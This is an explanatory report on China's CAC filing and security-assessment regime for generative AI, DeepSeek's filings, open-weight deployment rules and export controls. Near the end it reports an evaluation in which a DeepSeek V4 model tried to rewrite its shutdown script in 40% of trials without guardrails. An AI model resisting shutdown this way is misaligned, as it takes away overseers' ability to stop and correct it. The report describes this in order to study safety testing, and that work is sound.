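# DeepSeek and China's Filing System for Generative AI Services

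## How China's filing system worked by the end of 2024

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose chatbot topped Apple's free-app charts in both China and the United States around the Lunar New Year of 2025, according to the lawyer Ken Dai in *DeepSeek and China's AI Regulatory Landscape*. By then the chatbot had gone through a procedure that China requires of companies offering generative AI to its public: a security assessment and a "filing" with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, so its case is a useful test of what the procedure covers.

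### From news feeds to chatbots

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Matt Sheehan (2024) follows the procedure back to rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a news app or online shop shows each user. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and created an online algorithm registry. Providers whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people had to enter basic facts and a self-assessment report within ten working days of launch. China keeps similar registries, mostly just as records, for construction projects, published books and the colour of cars.

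Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video, took effect on 10 January 2023. They extended the registry to firms that supply the technology behind someone else's service. As written, they covered chatbots. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT five days after Chinese officials signed the rules, and the regulators decided they needed more specific ones.

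The regulators' first draft, from April 2023, was much stricter than the rules that followed. According to the Library of Congress (2023), Article 6 required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before offering a service to the public. Zou and Zhang (2025) point out in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* that the draft also covered services not offered to the public. It gave providers three months to retrain a model after they discovered unlawful output. After public consultation, the CAC narrowed the scope and reduced providers' duties.

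### What the Interim Measures cover

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and the Measures took effect on 15 August. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Under Article 2, a model's size, abilities and training method do not affect whether the Measures apply.

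Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide generative AI services. The definition expressly includes services provided through an API, which lets one company's software use a model running on another company's servers. A developer with no app of its own can therefore be a provider.

Article 17, which covers fewer services than Article 2, requires filing for those with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Their providers must carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and complete the filing prescribed by the 2022 algorithm rules. The draft explicitly required an application before launch, but Article 17 does not, which matters for the argument over what kind of system this is.

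None of the AI rules defines the phrase about public opinion. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an early analysis of the filing and assessment duties, 解 and 赵 (2023), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, borrowed a definition from a 2018 regulation that lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, livestreaming and similar services. They advised reading it broadly, since a service open to unspecified users, or one with a comment function, might well qualify. They were just as cautious about who counts as "the public". In their view, a business that sells only to other businesses may fall under the rules if a client offers the product to consumers, as with a customer-service bot. A trial version may count once enough people are testing it, and a company that offers a third party's model through its own app may become a provider itself.

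Article 21 of the Interim Measures mostly refers to other laws for penalties. Where those laws don't apply, it allows warnings, public criticism, orders to correct the violation and, in serious cases, suspension of the service. Dai gives a longer list of penalties for companies that fail to file, including removal from app stores, fines, loss of the business licence and even criminal liability. App stores had started enforcing before the new rules took effect. 解 and 赵 report that on 31 July 2023 a leading store operator removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps, telling the developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China.

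### Three procedures that are easy to confuse

Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed several Chinese lawyers, who said companies faced a "dual registration system." Companies had to complete the old algorithm filing, which was largely a formality. This was the same short form used for news feeds, and someone who read only Article 17 would expect a chatbot to need nothing more. But companies also had to go through a far more demanding procedure for generative AI models that no regulation spelled out. One lawyer explained that practice had started first and formal law-making might follow.

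Local governments have since written down some of that practice. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an undated guide for companies in the city, distinguishes three procedures.

Algorithm filing (*suanfa bei'an*) means entering an algorithm in the 2022 registry. A company registers online, waits for approval, and then submits its algorithm's details with a signed undertaking, a description of how it manages algorithm security, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. The law gives officials 30 working days to process the filing. According to 解 and 赵, filing usually took two to three months in 2023 because companies often had to correct their documents.

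Model filing (*bei'an*) is the demanding procedure, and from here on "filing" alone refers to it. The application goes to the provincial office of the CAC, which forwards it to the national CAC.

Registration (*dengji*) is for public applications that directly call, through an API or other means, a model someone else has already filed. The applicant submits much the same documents but no security assessment report, and receives a "launch number" instead of a filing number. The "dual" system that lawyers described in spring 2024 did not include this route, so it is probably the newest of the three.

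### Model filing, step by step

Under the Guangzhou guide, a company first reports to the provincial CAC office and collects a form. It prepares its materials according to the form and a list of assessment points, carries out an internal assessment, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.

The file describes the service, the algorithm, the training data and the company's arrangements for moderating content. The company submits it with its security assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, rules for the people who label training data, list of blocked keywords and set of test questions.

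The company also hands over details of its API and two kinds of test account, one with its added moderation policy in place and one without. The guide gives no reason for the two kinds, but they are probably needed because commercial chatbots usually run behind filters that screen what users type and what the model answers. A tester who sees only the finished product cannot tell whether a harmless reply came from the model or from the filter. The technical standard that companies test against defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output before any other processing, so testers need an account with the filters off to check it.

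The provincial office then reviews the papers and runs its own technical tests. If it is not satisfied, the company revises the papers or adjusts the model based on the office's feedback and submits again. Once the office is satisfied, the case goes to the national CAC, which examines the documents again and conducts its own technical review. A company that passes receives a filing number, which the CAC publishes on its website and the company can display in its app. A company that fails at this stage has to start the filing over.

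### What the tests measure

Most of the public information about what the assessment covers comes from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), published on 29 February 2024 by TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud business helped draft it.

It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subversion or separatism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property or leaking trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to sensitive uses like medical information or psychological counselling.

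To look for these risks, a company builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and banks of test questions. It should update the keywords weekly and the questions monthly. The general bank holds at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a third holds at least 500 that it should not refuse. The company then draws samples and compares the results with fixed pass marks.

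| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, by keyword and classifier | 10% of the data | 98% free of the 31 risks |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions for each of three checking methods | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
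| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | refuses no more than 5% |

As the last row shows, the bank of questions that a model should answer has to cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". To pass, a model therefore has to give acceptable answers on these subjects and cannot simply refuse every question about China.

Several features of the assessment may limit what these numbers prove. The company runs the tests itself or picks an outside agency to run them. For an in-house assessment, three responsible people sign the report, including the firm's legal representative. A report does not automatically fail if the company misses a requirement, because TC260 lets the company record partial compliance along with a plan to fix the gap. The tests use plain questions and answers. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's guide to the May 2024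 draft of the successor standard, notes that the draft does not require developers to try to trick the model into a forbidden answer. The guide also reports an anonymous Beijing tech worker's claim that firms can hide non-compliant training data from the regulator.

Enforcement seems to be stricter than the written standard. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, reported that provincial CAC offices often wanted better scores than the standard requires. It advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and to show a refusal rate of 97%. There are also official tests, and the government has published nothing about what they contain. Every insider Bit Wise spoke to expected content control to be their main focus.

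A full national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the 2024 document on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and DeepSeek is now among the drafting organisations. The standard keeps the 31 risks and the pass marks. The 90% mark for safe answers is in the main text, but the refusal rates, the sampling rules for training data and the sizes of the keyword and question banks have moved to an appendix marked "for reference". New provisions call for developers to check their models regularly for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger) and set rules for models that run on a user's own device.

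The 2025 standard drops the 2024 text's instruction that providers pay attention to long-term dangers, such as AI that deceives humans or copies itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. It also drops a clause on the supply security of chips.

It also drops a rule that required anyone building a service on a third party's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) to use one already filed with the authorities. Some readers took that rule as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3, but some Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that a company could still succeed if it fine-tuned the foreign model enough and showed that the result complied.

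### Registration or licence?

Foreign specialists disagreed about whether China had registration or licensing. They were discussing model filing (*bei'an*), which English-language writers often translate as "registration", and not the lighter *dengji* procedure.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar quoted by Bit Wise, reported that lawyers had observed that many AI firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and needed no licence before launch. Sheehan, however, wrote that in practice regulators ran the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

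The legal text tends to support Zhang's view. Article 17 of the Interim Measures borrows a filing procedure that providers originally completed after launch, and Article 23 deals separately with any administrative permits that other laws may require. The drafters could have used the word "licence", and their choice not to suggests that they didn't intend filing to be one.

The lawyers' accounts of 2024 suggest the opposite. They told Bit Wise that officials got access to a model before its release and could require several rounds of fine-tuning until its behaviour satisfied them. No company formally fails, but one that does not pass has to adjust its model and try again, and some may repeat this for a long time. Contact with the CAC appeared to continue after launch, much as it does for ordinary online platforms. On this evidence, Sheehan's description is the better one, at least for a public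 chatbot. Whatever the law calls the process, a company needs officials' permission if they can keep its product offline until they like its answers.

Zhang's lawyers may have been right about the cases they saw, since the process may have varied by province and by month. Bit Wise's own sources disagreed about whether companies start the process themselves or wait for the CAC to ask, and about whether provincial offices test models or just forward the paperwork. One lawyer said that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for a smaller group of high-risk models. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline model filing and lower the cost to companies.

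## DeepSeek's 2024 filing and the attention that followed R1

DeepSeek was on the CAC's published list by the month of Zhuang's promise. WIRED reported it as entry 152 in the August 2024 update, about five months before the company released R1, the model that made it famous abroad. The CAC had first released the list on 2 April 2024, with a model name, filing entity, territory and number for each service, according to DataGuidance's *China*, a short legal-news notice. Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, takes the list's totals from a CAC report: 64 services by December 2023, 188 by August 2024 and 302 by December 2024.

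### Three numbers, one filing

Developers who want to put an AI app on WeChat may have to show the filing numbers of the models it uses. SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs open models on its servers for such developers, publishes a guide that includes DeepSeek's numbers.

| Name | Procedure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Deepseek Chat | Filing of a generative AI service | Beijing-DeepseekChat-202404280016 |
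| DeepSeek large language model algorithm | Algorithm filing, as "technology supporter" | 110108970550101240011 |
| DeepSeekChat Qiu Suo dialogue generation algorithm | Algorithm filing, as "service provider" | 330105747635301240017 |

Of DeepSeek's three filings, only "Deepseek Chat" is a model filing. The other two are algorithm filings, which cover the model that DeepSeek supplies to other firms and its own chatbot. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a consultancy's analysis of CAC records up to April 2025, also counts three DeepSeek "registrations" across the two systems, but these are not three approved models.

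The filing number appears to include the filing date, 28 April 2024. SiliconFlow doesn't explain the format, but other numbers in Trivium's data also combine a place, name and date, such as "Beijing-MathGPT-20231016" for a model from the education company TAL. SiliconFlow links the entry to a CAC page dated 2 April, more than three weeks before the filing. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau directs companies to the same page and notes that the CAC updates it regularly, so 2 April is only the date of the first release.

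It is harder to establish who filed, because DeepSeek has one company in Hangzhou and another in Beijing. Exovera's *DeepSeek (深度求索)* (2025), a profile built from Chinese corporate records, dates the Hangzhou company to 17 July 2023, the same month regulators issued the Interim Measures. Liang Wenfeng, who also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek. Pei Tian is the legal representative of both the Hangzhou and Beijing companies.

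SiliconFlow does not name the filing entity, though the CAC's list has a column for it. The Beijing company probably made the filing, because the number starts with "Beijing" and companies apply through their provincial CAC office. For comparison, the number for Alibaba's logistics arm, which is also based in Hangzhou, starts with "ZheJiang", the province around the city.

Judging by the algorithm numbers, the Beijing company appears to have filed the underlying language model and the Hangzhou company the chatbot. Each number begins with what looks like a six-digit district code. The digits 330105 also begin the Hangzhou company's business registration number in Exovera's profile, and 110108 is the code for Haidian, a district of Beijing. SiliconFlow's links for these two entries lead to CAC announcements of 11 April and 12 June 2024.

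DeepSeek's own English-language documents don't settle which company filed. *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, its public explanation of how its models work, gives no filing number. An early, undated user agreement treats the Beijing and Hangzhou companies together as the provider and sends disputes to a court in the Hangzhou company's area. The terms of use that DeepSeek (2026) updated on 27 March name only a Hangzhou company as the owner and operator. If the Beijing company did file, the firm that foreign users now contract with is not the one on the CAC's list. This probably matters little in practice because the companies share management, but it is a reason not to write simply that "DeepSeek" filed.

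The early agreement also describes the product as an alpha test, open only to people who applied and got permission. The restriction would make sense for a company still waiting for its filing, since a chatbot open to anyone is plainly a public-facing service. DeepSeek may also just have wanted to keep the test small.

### One entry for every version

The list has no separate entry for R1. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, examined more than 6,000 records from the generative AI and deep synthesis lists, updated through November 2025, and found that both list models by family. The single "DeepSeek" entry from the first filing covers R1, the general-purpose model V3, released in December 2024, and V3.1 and V3.2, which followed later in 2025. DeepSeek's competitors Alibaba and Moonshot also released many models that year, which Qian found listed only as "Qwen" and "Kimi" respectively.

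Whichever model officials tested for DeepSeek's April 2024 filing was a predecessor of V3 and R1, so the filing does not show that Chinese regulators approved R1. Qian puts the usual time from application to listing at two to five months. If DeepSeek's case was typical, it applied between late November 2023 and late February 2024 and would have handed over its test accounts during that process.

R1 may still have undergone an official check before it reached the public. The Interim Measures require providers to file changes as well as new services, as the Guangzhou bureau's guide notes, and Bit Wise's lawyers described contact with the CAC continuing after launch. The public list would look the same if DeepSeek had amended its filing or officials had tested R1 in January 2025. According to Qian, regulators meant the deep synthesis list to capture updates, but only a few developers refiled,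 in 2022 and 2023.

DeepSeek released preview versions of V4 in April 2026, according to the German broadcaster DW. Qian's data end five months earlier, and there is no known separate or amended entry for V4. R1 left no visible trace in the filing records either, so the lack of an entry doesn't show whether DeepSeek went back to the regulator.

### From the app's launch to the April announcement

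DeepSeek launched its mobile app on 10 January 2025 and released R1 on 20 January, according to the encyclopedia article *DeepSeek (chatbot)*. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. By 27 January the app had passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. That day DW published *苹果应用商店下载量超越ChatGPT，DeepSeek究竟何方神圣？* (2025), a headline whose second half means roughly "who on earth is DeepSeek?"

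Much of the surprise was about cost. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Exovera compares those hours with about 39.3 million on the related H100 chip for models like Meta's Llama 3. The dollar figure covers only V3's training run, not the research that led up to it or the cost of building the company. Even so, the gap in chip hours unsettled people who had assumed that only the richest American firms could compete at this level.

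DeepSeek's fame made no visible difference to its filing, but state media mentioned the company when reporting on the filing system. On 8 April the CAC announced that 346 generative AI services had completed filing by the end of March. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) named DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot as examples. CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) mentioned the worldwide attention and the surge in AI investment that followed DeepSeek's rise.

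The announcement gave a running total, and DeepSeek's filing was by then nearly a year old, but a foreign reader could easily have thought that Beijing had just approved DeepSeek. Going by Cui's figure for December, only about 44 of the 346 services had been added since the new year. In English, both outlets also made a legal duty sound optional by writing that providers of services able to influence public opinion "may" complete filing or registration through local authorities.

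### What the filing told users abroad

Anyone who looked up DeepSeek's filing number in January 2025 would have learned that the Chinese regulator had accepted the service, and probably when. They could not have found out how the chatbot scored on the official tests or which version officials reviewed, because the company and the authorities do not publish the application file or the test results.

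The filing focused on content for the Chinese public and was not designed for this user either. People abroad had three worries, and the filing bears on each differently.

The most common worry was about user data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI developers on how much they disclose, quotes the privacy policy, under which DeepSeek may collect date of birth, email address or telephone number, password, prompts, uploaded files and chat history. Stanford gave DeepSeek zero on a question about which of its products supply user data for training. DeepSeek says that a small portion of its question-and-answer training data may draw on what users type, that it removes identifying details first, and that users can opt out.

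Foreign governments worried more about where user data went than about how the model was trained, because Chinese law can compel a company to share the data it holds with the authorities. A filing application includes a privacy policy, but a regulator in Beijing has little reason to treat data stored in China as a risk, so even a full and strict review would not have addressed their concern.

The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* reports that Ivan Tsarynny, the head of the firm Feroot Security, told ABC News he had decrypted parts of the code in DeepSeek's web version and found a hidden means of sending user data to China Mobile's online registry. China Mobile is a state-controlled telecommunications company that the US communications regulator barred from operating in the United States in 2019. Tsarynny's account is evidence about what the code could do, but it does not establish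 that DeepSeek sent anyone's data to China Mobile, or how many users the code could have affected. As far as outsiders can tell, China's filing tests don't check for hidden data transfers of this kind.

By contrast, the filing was informative about censorship. DW noted that users found the chatbot dodged questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Passing the assessment depends partly on such refusals, so the filing number was a reasonable warning to users abroad that DeepSeek had adapted its service to Chinese content rules.

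DeepSeek's early user agreement told users not to prompt the model into opposing the basic principles of the constitution, subverting state power, undermining the state's religious policy or insulting martyrs. DeepSeek reserved the right to review users' inputs and the model's answers, by machine or by hand, and to report violators to the authorities. The English terms of March 2026 drop the political items and list banned content much as an American service would, including hate, harassment, sexual material and incitement to violence. DeepSeek still reserves the right to run "risk filtering mechanisms" and to keep databases of illegal content features, so the softer list is weak evidence that the chatbot became any freer. DW was still describing the chatbot's evasions in April 2026.

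Governments began to restrict the app within days after it topped the American chart. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January 2025. The Associated Press' *Texas governor orders ban on DeepSeek, RedNote for government devices* (2025) reported that the governor banned the app from government devices the next day, together with the Chinese social network RedNote. Australia banned it from federal government devices in February. By April 2026 the American complaint had widened from the app to how Chinese companies made their models, and the White House alleged "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", in which one model is trained on another's answers. Bans on the app affected only people who used DeepSeek's own service, since anyone could still download the model and run it elsewhere.

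## Publishing weights and serving the public: who had to file, 2025–2026

In China, the organisations that ran DeepSeek's models themselves included large parts of the state. By about March 2025, DeepSeek features had been announced for government service systems in Guangdong, Jiangsu and elsewhere, according to *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a guide by 李 and 徐, two lawyers at the firm Guantao. Universities also installed copies on their own machines. Zhejiang University, for example, combined V3 with several AI agents in an assistant called "Zheda Xiansheng", roughly "Mr Zhejiang University".

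Companies with their own models also adopted DeepSeek. In *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次”*, 王, 黄 and 钟 (2025) of CCID, a think tank under China's industry ministry, counted the three state telecom operators and the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei among the firms that had done so by 1 April. Huawei, Honor and OPPO had announced R1 for their phones, and nearly 20 carmakers had announced partnerships. The researchers attributed this adoption to DeepSeek's performance, low cost and openness. DeepSeek had released earlier models under its own licence, but it released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard licence that allows commercial use without asking permission. The researchers urged the government to speed up the use of open models across the economy, but their recommendations don't mention filing.

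### One city, six situations

If a city government wants a DeepSeek assistant, the CAC's requirements depend on who will use it and how the city gets the model. The table lists the likely requirements, assuming that officials would treat any public app as able to influence public opinion.

| Situation | Filing or registration? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek publishes weights and nobody offers a service | Neither | Article 2 of the Interim Measures, by inference |
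| City staff use the assistant internally | Neither, for now | Article 2; 李 and 徐 |
| A public app calls the filed model through an API | Registration | Shanghai and Guangzhou guidance |
| A public app runs downloaded weights unchanged | Probably registration, but unsettled | "Other means" in the Guangzhou guidance |
| A public app runs a fine-tuned version | Probably filing | Article 17 |
| A host serves only users abroad | Neither | Article 2 |

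The Interim Measures exempt published weights only implicitly. Article 2 covers services that provide generated content to the public, and a file of parameters generates nothing until someone runs it. Article 22 supports this interpretation, since its definition of a provider mentions APIs but not downloads. Under that interpretation, DeepSeek could put R1's weights online in January 2025 without filing them, whatever its obligations for the chatbot.

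Internal use is the simplest option for the city. 李 and 徐 advise that an organisation deploying a model only for its own staff currently needs neither filing nor registration, so city clerks could draft letters with R1 without notifying the CAC. The city would have to be careful with pilots, though, because 解 and 赵 warned that a large enough trial may count as public.

The city becomes a provider once residents can use the assistant. If its app sends their questions to DeepSeek's servers through an API, registration is enough. 李 and 徐 cite the Shanghai regulator for this, and the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau gives almost the same rule. Article 17 doesn't mention registration, so the city would rely more on administrative practice than on the text of the Measures.

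If officials read the 2018 regulation literally, a city would have a weak case for arguing that a bot answering questions about parking permits can't sway public opinion. The regulation's list of covered services includes public accounts and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat), which are obvious places for a city to put an assistant. The city may also have to file its algorithm under the deep synthesis rules. It would then have ten working days to report any change, and twenty to cancel the filing after closing the service.

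Running a downloaded copy unchanged is the hardest case to classify. The Guangzhou guide extends registration to apps that directly call a filed model through an API or "other means", and a copy on the city's own servers could be one of those means. SiliconFlow gives DeepSeek's filing numbers to its own customers, which fits this reading. But "call" normally means sending a request to a service that someone else runs. In 2024, officials accepted a filing for DeepSeek's own service, built on an older model. If the filing covers only that, the city is offering an unfiled service and owes a full filing under Article 17.

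李 and 徐 repeat the phrase about other means without explaining it. The choice between filing and registration matters less than it might seem, because registrants submit much the same documents, including test accounts, but no security assessment report. Officials could still examine the city's own filter under registration, so registration seems more likely to apply, but a cautious city would ask its provincial CAC office before launch.

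Fine-tuning the model, or training it further on the city's own documents, changes its weights. The city could then hardly claim to be calling DeepSeek's filed model directly, so full filing is the safer assumption. Bit Wise's lawyers reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuned foreign models. The Guangzhou guide sets no threshold for how much tuning makes a new model. A city can avoid the question by leaving the weights unchanged and using software that finds relevant documents and adds them to each prompt.

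Article 2 covers only services to the public in mainland China, so a host whose users are all abroad needs neither procedure. This might apply to an assistant that the city's tourist office runs for people abroad who are planning a visit. Foreign regulators could still object. 李 and 徐 note that DeepSeek's app left South Korea's app stores on 15 February 2025, after the country's privacy authority asked what data it collected. Since October 2026, sending the model itself abroad may also require export registration, which the commerce ministry handles, not the CAC.

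### What happened to services that didn't file

Officials in Chongqing acted against unfiled services before the DeepSeek rush. 李 and 徐, citing the regulator's WeChat account, report that in the first half of 2024 officials found two websites, 灵象智问AI and 重庆哨兵拓展迷, offering generative AI without a security assessment or filing. They summoned the operators and told them to stop at once. They also shut down a ChatGPT service that a studio in the city's Nanchuan district had put online without an assessment.

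李 and 徐 mention no fines in these cases. Losing the service may be a sufficient penalty for a small operator. The cases are weak evidence of how officials would treat a city government running DeepSeek, since one involved an American model and all predate the government's enthusiasm for open models.

Filing also doesn't settle who is liable for what an open model produces. In a case that 李 and 徐 describe, a Hangzhou platform built an image generator on the open model Stable Diffusion, and users made pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman with it. The Hangzhou Internet Court found that the platform had not infringed copyright directly, because it took no part in what users uploaded and shared. But the court held it liable for contributing to the infringement because it had not taken reasonable care. A court would probably apply the same reasoning to a city that offered R1 to residents,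 even though DeepSeek trained the model.

### What a download leaves behind

DeepSeek tries to make its model safe by cleaning the training data and then training the model on examples of good behaviour. It also puts filters around its own service, but those filters do not come with the weights, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

Anyone who downloads the model therefore gets whatever refusals DeepSeek trained into it but has to build the rest of the safeguards. The downloaded model should still comply to some extent with Chinese content rules, because the security assessment covers its unfiltered answers. Fine-tuning may weaken that compliance.

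An evaluation by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, gives an idea of how much filters can matter. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia to test DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a version of its V4 model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November 2026 (程, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, 2026). In one test, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

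The guardrails prevented about seven in ten of these attempts. The CAC's content tests don't cover this behaviour, and the figures can't be used to estimate how often the bare weights produce banned political content. But they suggest that testing only the filtered service could badly understate what a downloaded copy will do.

Filing addresses part of the problem because officials can test the unfiltered model, but it applies only when someone wants to serve the Chinese public. An organisation that runs the weights for its own staff or for users abroad doesn't have to show the CAC anything or replace the missing filter.

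### Export rules reach the weights

Observers had wondered since R1 whether Beijing would keep allowing open-weight releases. In August, Webster (2026) judged in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. The ministries that handle trade and science made the next move in October.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment.

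A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the global top ten

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is under the size limit, but 荣 places it in the top ten. The top-ten condition will be awkward to apply because it depends on whose ranking officials use, and a model could drop out simply because its rivals improved.

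The proposal would also restrict models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and ban the export of models trained on "core data", regardless of size. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, describes these conditions as national data security measures.

The commerce ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that restricted technology counts as exported if it moves from China to another country. Access through an API, app or website doesn't count, nor does cloud software or a lightweight version that runs on a user's device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad does count, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

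The export controls don't cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so foreign users of V4-Pro can keep their copies of its weights. New open-source releases of restricted technology would need a licence, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically, more or less as soon as the company reports the export. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between past and future releases.

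The export proposal is nearly the reverse of the filing system. It would apply when the model itself leaves the country, but not to online services. The CAC's procedures apply when a service is offered to the Chinese public and have no separate step for weights.

From 16 October, when the catalogue was not yet final, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部) required companies to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. The requirement also covered exports already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other situations. Companies must state on the form who is exporting and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth.

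荣 traces the concern about ownership partly to Manus, a Chinese-built AI agent whose makers moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell it to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese officials blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was cancelled.

The ministry calls its interim step *dengji*, the same word the CAC uses for its lighter procedure for apps built on a filed model. The two are separate procedures involving different agencies, and completing one does not count towards the other.

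On 22 October 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the export registration and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. It didn't name the models. If the report is right, open release can by itself require a developer to register, presumably because a worldwide open licence allows use abroad.

English coverage used stronger language than the Chinese post, which describes companies completing a procedure. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), a republished Reuters story, reported "state approval" and said neither company had replied to requests for comment. The ministry's notice is a request for information and includes no safety test, so "approval" probably overstates what happened. The procedure was certainly not a CAC decision about DeepSeek's chatbot.

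The registration duty continued after comments closed on 15 November and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天 that companies now mainly wanted to know whether clearer operating instructions would follow.

### DeepSeek's own conditions for release

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. In it, the company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights and, for the first time, described when it would withhold them. The policy treats the online service and the weights as separate releases, so approval for one doesn't cover the other.

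DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. These are close to the dangers that were in the 2024 text but were dropped from the 2025 national standard. For each area, according to 程, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in the planned form of release reduce the risk enough. If DeepSeek plans to publish a model, evaluators test it with its external filters off.

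The company then places the model in one of three tiers for each area, by comparing it with other models.

| Tier | How the model compares | Can DeepSeek publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Yes, after the usual assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below the frontier | Only with further risk analysis, protective measures, unfiltered tests and the ethics committee's approval |
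| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | Only if the analysis finds a documented safety margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

DeepSeek's red lines draw on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that a model's tier depends on its abilities in each area, not on its overall benchmark ranking. A model with middling general abilities could still be placed in L3 if it were unusually good at hacking.

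Because the tiers are relative, a DeepSeek model that would have needed special approval can drop to L1 if another company publishes a stronger model, even though it is as dangerous as before. This makes some sense if the question is how much harm one more release adds. But several companies could each follow such a policy while the most capable open model kept getting more dangerous. DeepSeek tells its evaluators to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which may limit this effect.

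Outsiders would have trouble checking the result. DeepSeek promises to publish a statement with each model explaining the risks it assessed and why it went ahead, but ChinaTechNews points out that the company doesn't commit to releasing the full safety-margin analysis for its top tier. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams including safety, legal, product and operations. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to.

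The policy may no longer be in force. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported on 4 December that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website a day after posting it. The article relied on copies that users had saved and gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting the text or reconsidering the commitments in it.

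## What observers concluded about the filing system, 2025–2026

### Did the rules hold DeepSeek back?

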